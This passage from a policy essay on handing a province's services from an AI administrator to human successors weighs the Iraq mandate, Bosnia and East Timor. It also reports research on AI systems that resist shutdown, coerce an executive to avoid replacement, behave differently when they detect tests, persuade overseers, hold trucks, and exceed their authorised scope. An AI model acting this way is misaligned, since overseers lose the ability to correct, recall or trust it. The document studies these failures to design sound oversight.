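On two of the five conditions, the Commission treated a lack of evidence against Iraq as evidence that Iraq had met them. Iraq passed on military security partly because Britain, the departing administrator, had promised to defend it. The Commission had asked for a guarantee because it could not inspect the country, and it then accepted the guarantee in place of an inspection. It wrote that it could not have considered ending the mandate without Britain's declaration of responsibility.

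Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932, after formally pledging to protect its minorities. In August 1933 Iraqi troops and local irregulars massacred Assyrians at Simele and in nearby villages. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. Britain had accepted moral responsibility without specifying a penalty or remedy.

Britain also kept power in Iraq after the mandate ended. According to History Today's *Creating Iraq’s Military State*, the 1930 treaty let Britain keep military bases in the country and left Iraq dependent on Britain. British forces fought from one of these bases, the airfield at Habbaniya, in 1941 when they overthrew an Iraqi government that had turned against them. The Commission had examined the treaty and called some of its terms "somewhat unusual", but concluded that they did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence.

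It is not clear that the Commission should have kept Iraq under British rule. Many Iraqis had wanted the British out for a decade, and a longer mandate might have brought more revolts without making the army treat Assyrians any better. States with long histories of self-government have also massacred minorities, so Simele does not prove that Iraq was unable to govern itself. The Commission could offer only a written undertaking, but an inspector in the Assyrian villages might have given the Council a reason to insist on stronger protection before independence, or to help people who wanted to leave.

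Many people fear that a dependent certifier will keep the administrator in office too long. Bosnia, where the sponsors judge whether their own office has finished its work, gives some support to that fear. In Iraq, where the administrator wanted to leave, the same dependence produced an approval that may well have come too early.

### How much a certificate tells the council

Suppose the province's customs office has a 50 per cent chance of being ready, and the certifier passes a ready office 90 per cent of the time and an unready one 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such offices, 55 would pass, 45 of them ready and 10 unready. The probability that an office that passes is ready is therefore 45/55, or about 82 per cent.

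Now suppose the administrator wants to stay and withholds evidence of the officers' good work, so that a ready office passes only half the time. If the outcomes of the reviews are independent of one another, the office needs an average of 1/0.5 = 2 reviews to pass, up from 1/0.9 = 1.1. With reviews six months apart, the average delay after the first review rises from about three weeks to six months.

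An administrator that wants to leave would hide the officers' mistakes. Suppose this raises an unready office's chance of passing from 20 to 60 per cent.

| | Full evidence | Good work hidden | Mistakes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ready office passes | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that an unready office passes | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance that an office is ready if it passes | 82% | 71% | 60% |
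| Chance that an office is ready if it fails | 11% | 38% | 20% |
| Average number of reviews before a ready office passes | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |

Hiding good work causes delay and also makes a failing result a less reliable sign that an office is unready. With full evidence, an office that fails is almost certainly unready, and the council can sensibly prepare for the worst. If the administrator has hidden the good work, more than a third of the offices that fail are ready, but the council cannot tell which ones.

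Repeated reviews make it more likely that an unready office will pass by chance. An office that stays unready has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one review, but a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of five. A council eager for an early handover could keep requesting reviews until the office passed. Requiring two passes in a row would reduce this risk. A ready office would pass both reviews 81 per cent of the time and an unready one 4 per cent, so an office that passed both would have a 95 per cent chance of being ready.

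These figures assume that the results of the reviews are independent. If the administrator withholds the same file every time, a ready office may fail every time, and the average of two reviews is far too optimistic. Two passes based on the same doctored records are little better evidence of readiness than one. The certifier needs different evidence for each review, which it cannot get if the administrator supplies all of it.

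### When the system knows it is under inspection

The certifier in the province is examining human officers, but it also has to watch the AI system, because the officers' results depend partly on how the system treats them. The system might send them past valuations within seconds while inspectors are in the building and take an hour on every other day. The inspectors would then accurately record that the system was helping its successors promptly, but they would miss the delays on other days.

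Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests without advanced AI. Its cars' software recognised when a laboratory test was under way and turned up the pollution controls until it ended. Researchers at West Virginia University found large discrepancies by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and the company admitted the scheme in 2015.

Language models can recognise many tests without anyone programming them to. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts of AI models at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

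Those models are well over a year old and their successors are far more capable, so the 2025 score is a poor guide to what a current system could do. It also measured whether models could recognize a test when asked, and a system that can do this doesn't necessarily behave differently during one. But Anthropic reported later in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some of their tests when researchers suppressed its internal signals associated with being tested. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have tried to find out how the scorer worked on their own initiative.

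Much of the work the province cares about is real, so the certifier can sample it from ordinary weeks after they have ended, when it is too late for the system to behave differently. This is easier than making tests more realistic, which becomes harder as models improve. The certifier could compare the system's response times to officers' questions in the test week with those in the other 25 weeks of the half-year. It should take those times from the officers' own computers, since the system could edit its own logs.

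### Persuading the certifier

An administrator can also win over a certifier through argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared how well an AI system and 56 elite debaters could change people's minds in written conversation. Each debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had competed for an average of nearly nine years.

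The researchers gave the debaters some advantages. The debaters voted on which policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other people in the study had to argue the same ones. The debaters spent an average of eight hours preparing, were paid £30 an hour, and could earn bonuses and prizes. They moved people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI moved attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), for a total effect of roughly 13 points.

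Unlike a member of the public discussing a policy, an inspector works from a checklist and a sample of cargo files. She also has training, colleagues and a professional reputation, and the experiment did not measure how much these would protect her from being persuaded. But the study used debaters because earlier research had found that conversations dense with facts were especially effective at shifting policy attitudes. An AI administrator would know more about the province than anyone else and could choose which facts to mention.

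The system could mislead an inspector without lying. Asked whether the land registry was ready, it could describe four difficult inheritance disputes in accurate detail and leave the impression that most claims were like them. To guard against this, the certifier could send questions in writing, require answers of a fixed length with the supporting files attached, and publish the exchange after the handover. The inspectors who score the officers would never talk to the system. Its written answers could still be persuasive, but the contractor's critics would at least be able to read the same text.

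### Reasons on the record

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, under which judges with no training in chemistry or finance have long reviewed the decisions of expert agencies. The agency knows more than the court and may have drifted from the purpose for which Congress created it. Judges often cannot tell whether its decision was right, but they can check whether it gave reasons, considered all the evidence, and gave the reasons it really acted on rather than better ones its lawyers thought of later.

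Caputo suggests asking the same of AI systems that make governance decisions, and calls the result a partial guarantee. In the province, this would help most with the land registry. An inspector may not know which of two families owns a plot, but she can check whether the file contains both families' documents and whether the system recorded its reasons on the day it ruled. If it wrote them all in the week before the inspection, the successor may inherit a registry whose recorded reasons are unreliable.

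However, an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and the system can write a convincing explanation for either outcome. Caputo, who presents his framework as preliminary, hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning could eventually reveal more about an AI system's motives than courts can learn about an official's. For now, the certifier can test a stated reason by checking other cases where it should have applied. If the system rejected one family's claim because a stamp was missing, it should also have rejected other families' claims that lacked the stamp.

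This cannot replace trying out the officers. A registry could have perfect reasons in every file and no clerk who understood them.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

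Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were often higher. Under the new rules, the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by about 80 per cent. Plants audited under the new rules then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not say how much each contributed. But the auditors came from the same industry and had the same instruments as before, so the dishonesty seems to have come largely from the arrangement they worked under.

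AI companies and governments promised several forms of outside scrutiny in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits through legislation.

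Embedding evaluators inside a company is the most useful model for access. They can watch decisions as people make them, whereas the Mandates Commission had to wait in Geneva for the annual report. The model is weaker on appointment and pay. A company that volunteers to let evaluators in can presumably also choose them and decide when they leave. If it pays them too, they are in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. A negative finding would then have an effect only if the company was willing to act on it or was embarrassed by its publication.

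The White House accord has a similar weakness. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so a bad report from the external auditor has no legal consequence under the accord itself. A statutory audit can be stronger, provided the statute protects the auditor's appointment and sets a consequence for failing. An annual audit would still be too slow for the province, because the second audit of a system with a 24-month term would come just as the term ended.

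All of these arrangements assess whether a developer manages its AI models safely. The province should want its contractor to pass such an audit, but the audit would not show whether a customs officer can value a load of cement. An AI system could behave impeccably for two years while nobody else in the province learned to use the land register.

### A certifier for the province

If either side chose the certifier alone, the council might appoint someone who would pass its officers too readily, and the donors might appoint someone who would never pass them. Instead, each could appoint one member of a three-member body, and those two could choose the third from a foreign audit office. If they have not agreed within 30 days, the third member would be drawn by lot from a list that both sides approved before the first day. Only the council and the donors together could dismiss a member, and they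 would have to publish the reason.

The delegating body should put the certifier's whole budget into a separate account before the system starts work. Otherwise a council or donor that disliked the month-18 report could cut the money for the 90-day check. The certifier's members should also agree not to work for the contractor for three years afterwards.

The certifier has to gather its own data. It would select the cargoes for the customs test and have an independent appraiser value them. For the payroll, its staff could visit 40 schools on a day of their choosing and count the teachers. For the registry, they could ask families on randomly chosen plots who lived there and compare the answers with the register. They would need their own technicians and interpreters. Having their own interpreters answers part of Humphrys's objection to a resident observer. If they used an AI system to search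 the files, it should come from a different developer than the administrator.

Sampling 150 land files and visiting 40 schools might occupy a small team for several months in a province short of trained people. The donors could reasonably object that the money would be better spent on training clerks. The certifier can reduce the cost by letting clerks from one office help inspect another, which would also train them, as long as they don't score their own colleagues.

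For each benchmark, the certifier should report that the successor has met it, that the successor has not met it, or that there is too little evidence to judge. The Mandates Commission in effect lacked the third option when it considered whether Iraq could run its services and keep the peace, and it passed Iraq without knowing whether it could. In the province, too little evidence on customs would lead to the simplest handover, with flat-rate duties and visiting officers, until someone had tested the staff properly. An early handover would require the certifier to find that the successor had met the benchmark.

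The certifier may also fail to report, since two members might fall out or the third might resign in month 17. The statute should set a deadline at the end of month 18. If no report has arrived by then, the council would prepare the simplest handover for every service. A missing report would never extend the system's term, which would still end in month 24. If the contractor had prevented the report by locking the inspectors out of the records, it would lose the fifth of its fee that the province was holding back.

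## Keeping a human power of recall that can be used

In month 9, the province's customs system starts holding every truck from one border village, and nobody can say why. The expiry date is 15 months away, and the certifier doesn't report until month 18. The council needs recall, the power to end or suspend the system's authority before its term is up.

The council can use that power only if it has a legal right to stop the system, a technical way to do it, and officials willing to give the order. All three can weaken while the system is working well.

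The legal right weakens when people disagree about who holds it, or when a court strikes down the procedure, as happened to Congress in *Chadha*. The technical means decay as the staff and systems around the switch change. An engineer who knew the procedure leaves, the contractor moves a server, or the payroll program starts to rely on customs data, so that stopping the customs service also stops payroll. If such changes have a 10 per cent chance of disabling the switch each quarter, and nobody tests it, the chance that it still works after two years is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

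Staff can make a fault worse if they have never practised stopping it. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market over 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which produced more bad orders.

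Officials' willingness to use the recall power probably fades fastest. An official who stops a payroll system gets the blame on the next payday, whereas the harm from leaving a biased land registry running may take years to appear. Each month without a visible problem also makes the system look safer and the fallback look worse.

### How Bosnia's High Representative gained his powers

The Dayton agreement gave the High Representative the final say on how to interpret its annex on civilian matters. The UN Security Council (1997) reaffirmed this when it agreed to appoint Carlos Westendorp, a Spanish diplomat. Westendorp wanted a stronger reading of his authority under the annex, and the office's sponsors gave him one at a Peace Implementation Council meeting in Bonn in December 1997.

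OHR's *PIC Bonn Conclusions* "welcomes" Westendorp's intention to make binding decisions "as he judges necessary". He could decide when and where the common institutions met and who chaired them, and impose interim measures when the parties could not agree. He could also take "other measures" to carry out the peace agreement, including action against officials who broke their commitments under it. These became known as the Bonn powers, and later High Representatives used them to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. OHR's *Statement to the Media* (1997), issued after the Bonn meeting, reported that the sponsors expected Westendorp to use the powers and promised to back him.

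Each interim measure would last until Bosnia's own institutions adopted a decision consistent with the peace agreement. But the High Representative had the final say on how to interpret the agreement's civilian annex, so he could influence whether a replacement qualified. The passage on his powers included no end date for them and no procedure for removing him. It gave the Steering Board the job of providing "political guidance".

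Lawyers still dispute whether the meeting could confer such powers. In *The ‘Bonn Powers’ of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, Banning (2015) calls their legal basis a "figment". An opinion piece in New Eastern Europe (2025) draws on his argument that the Security Council never decided that the office could make binding decisions, and only reaffirmed what the sponsors had concluded. The office's defenders can point out that the Council has repeatedly endorsed the Bonn conclusions.

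People dismissed under the powers had nowhere to appeal. Bosnia's Constitutional Court found that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Ten days after the Court published its ruling, the Steering Board extended the mission to June 2008 with the powers intact, according to the European Stability Initiative's *Legal Dynamite*.

### Who could remove him?

The Steering Board appoints the High Representative, and the Security Council usually endorses the choice. In 2021 the Board chose Christian Schmidt, a German politician, over Russia's objection. Russia and China then asked the Security Council to end the Bonn powers immediately and close the office within a year. The draft failed, with only Russia and China in favor and the other thirteen members abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Turns Down Resolution That Would End Powers*, Russia declared the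 post vacant because the Council had not approved Schmidt. The United States replied that the Board did not need unanimity and had never needed the Council's endorsement.

Schmidt therefore held office for nearly five years while two permanent members of the Security Council denied that he held it legally. A province could get into the same position if its council and donors each believed that they alone could recall the system. One would then order the bank to stop payments while the other ordered it to continue.

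On 11 May 2026 Schmidt announced that he would leave. The next day he told the Security Council that this was his "personal decision" (Aydogan, 2026). Later that month he told a German newspaper that he had been under "enormous and surprising pressure from the U.S." to go earlier than planned. Several diplomats and analysts confirmed the pressure to Reuters (*Bosnia seeks new peace envoy after sudden Schmidt exit*, The Straits Times). American officials did not immediately comment.

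Accounts of the motive differ. A European ambassador told Reuters that Washington saw Schmidt as a remnant of the Biden years. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung linked the pressure to a planned US-backed gas pipeline, according to Daily Sabah's *International envoy for Bosnia quits under reported US pressure*. The State Department had also said publicly that the era of American-led nation-building was over. If the reports are right, one powerful sponsor obtained a recall without a vote or a published reason, five years after a formal attempt failed.

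### The office outlasts the person

The sponsors could not agree on a successor. The United States backed an Italian diplomat and the Europeans a French one. In June, Stern's *Streit um Nachfolge von Bosnien-Beauftragten Schmidt* (2026) reported an American threat to withdraw. On 30 June the Board made Schmidt's deputy, the American diplomat Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July. European Western Balkans' *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH* (2026) reported that the Board aimed to make a permanent appointment by 14 July. The Board met that day without choosing anyone, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora*. In December Crishock was still in the post and said he would stay until the sponsors reached consensus, N1 reported.

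Milorad Dodik, the Bosnian Serb leader, had good reason to welcome Schmidt's departure, having lost the presidency of Republika Srpska after being convicted of disobeying Schmidt's decisions. But the Board instructed Crishock to protect every decision that earlier High Representatives had made. In October, Crishock's first report to the Security Council repeated the office's long-standing criticisms of Republika Srpska, and Dodik complained of "copy-and-paste", according to N1's *OHR upozorio na opasan scenarij u BiH*. He was still demanding that the Council annul the earlier decisions.

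Replacing one AI model with another would have much the same effect. If the province recalled the customs system and the contractor installed a newer version the next morning, the new model would inherit the same keys, valuation table and legal powers, and might hold the same trucks. Like the cap on extensions, a recall order should therefore apply to the job, whichever model is doing it, and last until the delegating body grants the authority again.

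The Board seems to have limited what Crishock could do. The analyst Adi Ćerimagić said in European Western Balkans' *Ćerimagić* (2026) that the acting High Representative could use executive powers only if someone threatened past decisions or the peace agreement, and only with the sponsors' explicit political support. That would amount to a partial recall of the Bonn powers. But Crishock said in December that he would "fully carry out the mandate", and the Board's published statement is vague enough to fit either account. A province that wants to limit its system should list the powers it is withdrawing.

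Bosnia also shows how willingness fades. Wolfgang Petritsch, a former High Representative, said in 2025 that Bosnian politics would have "addiction syndrome" for as long as the office existed. The political scientist Franz-Lothar Altmann agreed that local leaders had become comfortable blaming the office, but feared that closing it might break up the country. European Western Balkans quotes both men. Both could be right, because thirty years of dependence would make an exit more necessary and more dangerous.

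### Overseeing an agency that knows more

American administrative law is a less discouraging precedent. Caputo draws several lessons from it that are relevant to recall, besides the duty to give reasons, which would help the certifier.

A narrow mandate makes recall easier because a layperson can see when the system has exceeded it. An instruction to "value each cargo at the price of comparable goods" is much easier to police than one to "manage the province's trade". Under US law, Congress must likewise give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might keep some decisions for themselves, such as how to design the autonomous use of AI in the military.

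Agencies also have to give notice of new rules and consider comments from the people affected, who often know things that officials don't. In the province, the truck drivers would know about the holds long before any council member did. If enough of them complained, the council could be required to consider a suspension.

An agency should not have final authority to interpret its own powers. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. In Caputo's account, that deference had given agencies too much autonomy. The Bonn meeting did roughly the opposite of the Court when it endorsed the High Representative's own reading of his mandate.

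The comparison works less well for an emergency. A court may take a year to review a rule, which is too slow when trucks are stuck at the border. When a court finds a rule unlawful, it usually sends the matter back to the same agency, which is a sensible way to correct the agency but leaves it in charge. Agencies also consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an unlawful order. Rost adds that legislators can judge a central bank by its inflation record and replace its leaders, but that overseers could be unable to judge the performance of a far more capable system at all.

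Caputo is more hopeful, partly because algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. But he accepts that administrative law fits many AI problems poorly. Its remedies depend on an agency obeying when it loses in court, and an AI system might not obey.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. Such a system would tolerate or even assist a shutdown, and would not deceive or manipulate its overseers. If its off switch broke, it would repair the switch or at least report the problem. It would also preserve its overseers' control when it modified itself or created new programs.

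Their paper shows why this is hard to build. Suppose the designers give a system one goal for normal work and another, shutting down safely, that takes over when somebody presses a button. If the system expects to score 50 by working and 0 by shutting down, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down scores 60 instead, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

The designers could add a bonus of 50 to the shutdown score, so that the system scores the same whether or not it is shut down. It would then have no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown, but also no reason to keep the shutdown button working or to build one into any new program it writes. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

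Rost identifies a few ways a very capable system might still accept shutdown. It might value human control, or its design might make the controls impossible to evade. It might also conclude that it should accept control because people's trust helps it govern well. A less capable system might be unable to get around the controls. The province can rely partly on that inability if the bank and the customs posts have the power to refuse the system's keys.

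### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) suggest in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty could give a system a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to stop it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human stops only the bad plans.

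Humans make mistakes, so suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Now let the human misjudge any plan, good or bad, at rate *e*. She approves a good plan with probability 1 − *e* and wrongly approves a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting for her is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

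This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the system is 95 per cent confident in its plan, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the limit on *e* falls to 0.05. With these payoffs, the system should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability the system assigns to its own plan being bad.

| | System 60% confident | System 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
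| Value of acting at once | 2 | 9 |
| Value of waiting, if the human errs 2% of the time | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Value of waiting, if the human errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Value of waiting, if the human errs 45% of the time | 1.5 | 5 |

The first system would therefore still defer to a council that is right nine times out of ten, but the second would not. The second system's refusal would be reasonable if its confidence were justified. But a system that is wrongly certain has the same incentive to ignore the council, even though this is when the council most needs to stop it.

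Ryan Carey made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader approach in which a machine learns what people want from their behavior. Carey showed that a programming error in the machine's list of possible human goals can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the registry's designers forgot that the council might care about keeping families in their homes. The system would then learn nothing about its plan from an order to stop evictions, and it might treat the order as a mistake. Carey argued for systems that would shut down as long as one small, verified component worked, even if the rest of the design contained errors.

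Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) offered a partial answer in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They studied how a robot might detect that its model of human goals was wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. This would help with the registry if the system noticed that the council's orders matched none of the goals on its list. But the error-detecting code could also contain errors, so Carey's argument for a simple component outside the system still seems right.

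### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the difficulty more generally in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that look harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

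The theorems also suggest that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent expects one unit of value from every future month in office, but discounts each month by half relative to the one before. Its future months are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to 1. If it discounts each month by only 5 per cent, they are worth 19. The more patient agent would give up far more to avoid a shutdown today, yet patience is useful in an administrator that has to maintain roads or a land register.

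Thornley's own reply is to drop the condition that an agent can compare any two outcomes, which most theories of rational choice assume. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent could prefer a good month of work to a bad month, but it would have no preference between one month and two, so it would not give anything up to delay the button press. He and several colleagues trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly this way. Nobody has shown that the method works for a system capable of running a payroll office.

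*Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI system the sole final goal of being shut down and making it do useful work to earn that. A dangerous system of this kind would probably switch itself off. But it might also misbehave so that people would switch it off. In the province, for example, it could misvalue cargoes until the council lost patience and shut it down.

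The theorems describe agents with stable preferences. It is unclear how well language models fit that description, so researchers have also tested directly whether models accept shutdown.

### Do current models accept shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of simple tasks and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow it. In a later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested more models and found rates of up to 97 per cent in some conditions, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

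Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the early results came from ambiguous instructions. The models had been told both to finish their tasks and to allow a shutdown, and the instructions may not have made clear which mattered more. When the researchers specified that shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared in their tests. The Palisade group replied that clearer wording helped but did not eliminate the behaviour in every model they tested. They also found that models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it appeared in the operator's standing instructions than in the user's message. This is awkward for a province, which would naturally put its recall rule in the standing instructions.

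The two sides disagree about motive more than about behaviour. The customs trucks remain stuck whether a model ignores a shutdown to finish a task or to preserve itself. The motive matters for the remedy because better instructions might fix confusion but would be much less likely to fix a hidden goal.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to coerce the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and reported no such behaviour in real use. Opus 4 coerced the executive much more often when it said the situation was real (55 per cent) than when it said it was in a test (6.5 per cent). Statements like these are weak evidence of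 what a model has inferred, but they suggest that good behaviour in a test may be misleading.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares this kind of research to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It calls for better controls and less talk of what models "want". This criticism applies more to claims about motives than to counts of failed shutdowns.

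All of those models are now old. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests measured whether the model stayed within its assignment, not whether it accepted shutdown, but they give no reason to assume that newer models respect limits more reliably.

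The same month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving it was costly, but easier than withdrawing a model already in use, because no customer depended on it yet. The province will have to make its decision while teachers are waiting to be paid.

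### Recall rules for the province

A recall order should go to the bank, the customs posts and the registry, which would immediately reject the system's current key. Otherwise, the system could keep working for up to seven days, until its weekly key expired. The system would also receive the order, and a corrigible system would help carry it out, but the suspension would not depend on its help.

Suspending the system should take fewer votes than restarting it. Suppose the system has a fault, and each of the council's nine members independently has a 40 per cent chance of noticing it and voting to suspend. At least five would vote to suspend only 27 per cent of the time, but at least three would do so 77 per cent of the time. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of voting to suspend when nothing is wrong, at least three would do so about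 5 per cent of the time, and five almost never. Real council members influence one another, so the actual rates would differ, but a few unnecessary suspensions seem worth accepting to catch many more real faults.

The European Union's "yellow card" also has a threshold of one third. National parliaments holding a third of the votes can make the European Commission review a draft law on a matter they think should be left to member states. Rost describes the first use, in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal but cited a lack of support among governments. It could have kept the proposal, because a yellow card only obliges it to review the draft. In the province, by contrast, three of the nine votes should stop the service, and the full delegating body would then need its ordinary majority to restart it.

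The council should not be the only body able to give the order, because its members may like the revenue the system collects. The donors, the certifier and a provincial judge should each be able to suspend a service, and the head of customs should be able to suspend customs. Any of them could use this power as a bargaining threat, so whoever gives the order should have to publish a reason within a day, which nobody did when Schmidt left. The same body should not be able to suspend the same service twice on the same facts.

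Officials will be more willing to act if they can stop one service without stopping the others:

| Service | What a suspension stops | What the system may still do | A drill succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | Valuing, releasing and holding cargo | Answer officers' questions about past cargoes | Officers release every waiting truck that passes inspection, and no machine-made decision takes effect after the first hour |
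| Payroll | Changing the staff list and ordering payments | Supply copies of past payslips | The bank rejects a small test payment made with the system's key |
| Land registry | Ruling on claims and adding entries | Show files to clerks, without editing them | The registry rejects a test entry, and clerks find 20 files chosen by lot |

Recall works only if services can be suspended separately. If payroll needs a live connection to customs, suspending customs will also stop teachers' pay. A drill would let the council find this out before a real suspension.

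Each service should have one drill every quarter, on a day the certifier draws by lot. The official on duty would give a real order through the usual channel, and the service would run without the system until the next morning. The order should look the same as in an emergency, so that neither the system nor the contractor can behave well only for drills. If staff repair whatever the drill exposes, the 10 per cent quarterly risk of a broken switch no longer accumulates to 57 per cent over two years. Drills also make the order less frightening to give. They cost money and delay some cargo, so the customs drill could start in the evening, when few trucks cross.

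Officials will still hesitate if a mistaken recall can end their careers. Suppose an unnecessary suspension does the province 1 unit of harm and an uncorrected fault does 10. The province should want a suspension whenever the chance of a fault is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. But the official who gives the order may receive 5 units of blame for a mistaken suspension and only 1 for a missed fault, because people blame the contractor for the fault. She will then wait until she is 5/6, or about 83 per cent, sure that there is a fault.

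The statute should protect anyone who orders a recall in good faith from dismissal and lawsuits, even if the system turns out to have been working perfectly. The contractor should receive its normal fee during a suspension unless an inquiry finds a fault, so that it has less reason to fight the order. Its engineers should not train the system to maximise its hours in operation, because that would reward the system for avoiding recall.

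## Keeping people able to take over

A recall drill tests whether the province's officers can run customs for one night. Running it permanently takes more people with more practice, and every exit mechanism depends on having them. Without them, the council will probably renew the system's authority, the certifier can only report the shortage, and officials will hesitate to order a recall.

A competent administrator can unintentionally make people less able to take over, because officials get little practice and a council with clean accounts has little reason to pay for trainees. The UN had a similar problem in East Timor, which it governed from October 1999 to May 2002.

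### East Timor as an "empty shell"

After East Timor voted for independence in August 1999, militias backed by parts of the Indonesian military burned towns and villages across the territory. Howard (2013), in *State-building through neotrusteeship*, reports that they destroyed about 70 per cent of the physical infrastructure. Sergio Vieira de Mello, the Brazilian diplomat who headed the UN mission, UNTAET, had near-total powers and described his job as "benevolent despotism".

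Lemay-Hebert (2011) argues in *The “Empty-Shell” Approach* that these powers followed from UN officials' shared belief that the violence had left an "empty shell" without institutions, so nearly everything had to come from outside. Their planners had orders to adapt the plan for Kosovo.

The UN Development Programme warned at the time against treating East Timor as empty and urged the new administration to make itself redundant as soon as possible. A 1999 World Bank assessment, carried out with Timorese staff, found that 20 to 25 per cent of civil servants had left, which implies that most had stayed. The National Council of Timorese Resistance, which united the independence movement, was already holding village elections and appointing representatives at every level.

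UNTAET's staff saw that this worked well. A leaked report from one district called the Council's role in distributing aid extremely important, because the aid agencies had failed to organise food supplies. A report from another district described the Council as efficient and widely trusted. Both reports still recommended that UNTAET take over the work, and one explained that people needed to see UNTAET as the authority.

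The mission also gave all judicial power to new formal courts and took more than a year to officially acknowledge that village chiefs were still settling most disputes. In a 2003 survey, 84 per cent of respondents found the local system easier to understand than the courts. Lemay-Hebert accepts that the UN had reasons for caution, since traditional justice conflicted with some basic rights, especially women's.

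### The transfer of posts and powers

In March 2000 Jarat Chopra, who ran UNTAET's district administration, resigned because he thought the UN had no meaningful timetable for transferring power. By his count, the capital had 174 professional staff that January, while the territory's 13 districts had 17 in total. Vieira de Mello changed course that spring and began what became known as Timorisation. In May the mission decided to recruit Timorese deputies as "understudies" to the UN's district administrators, according to the United Nations. The first three Timorese district administrators started in September.

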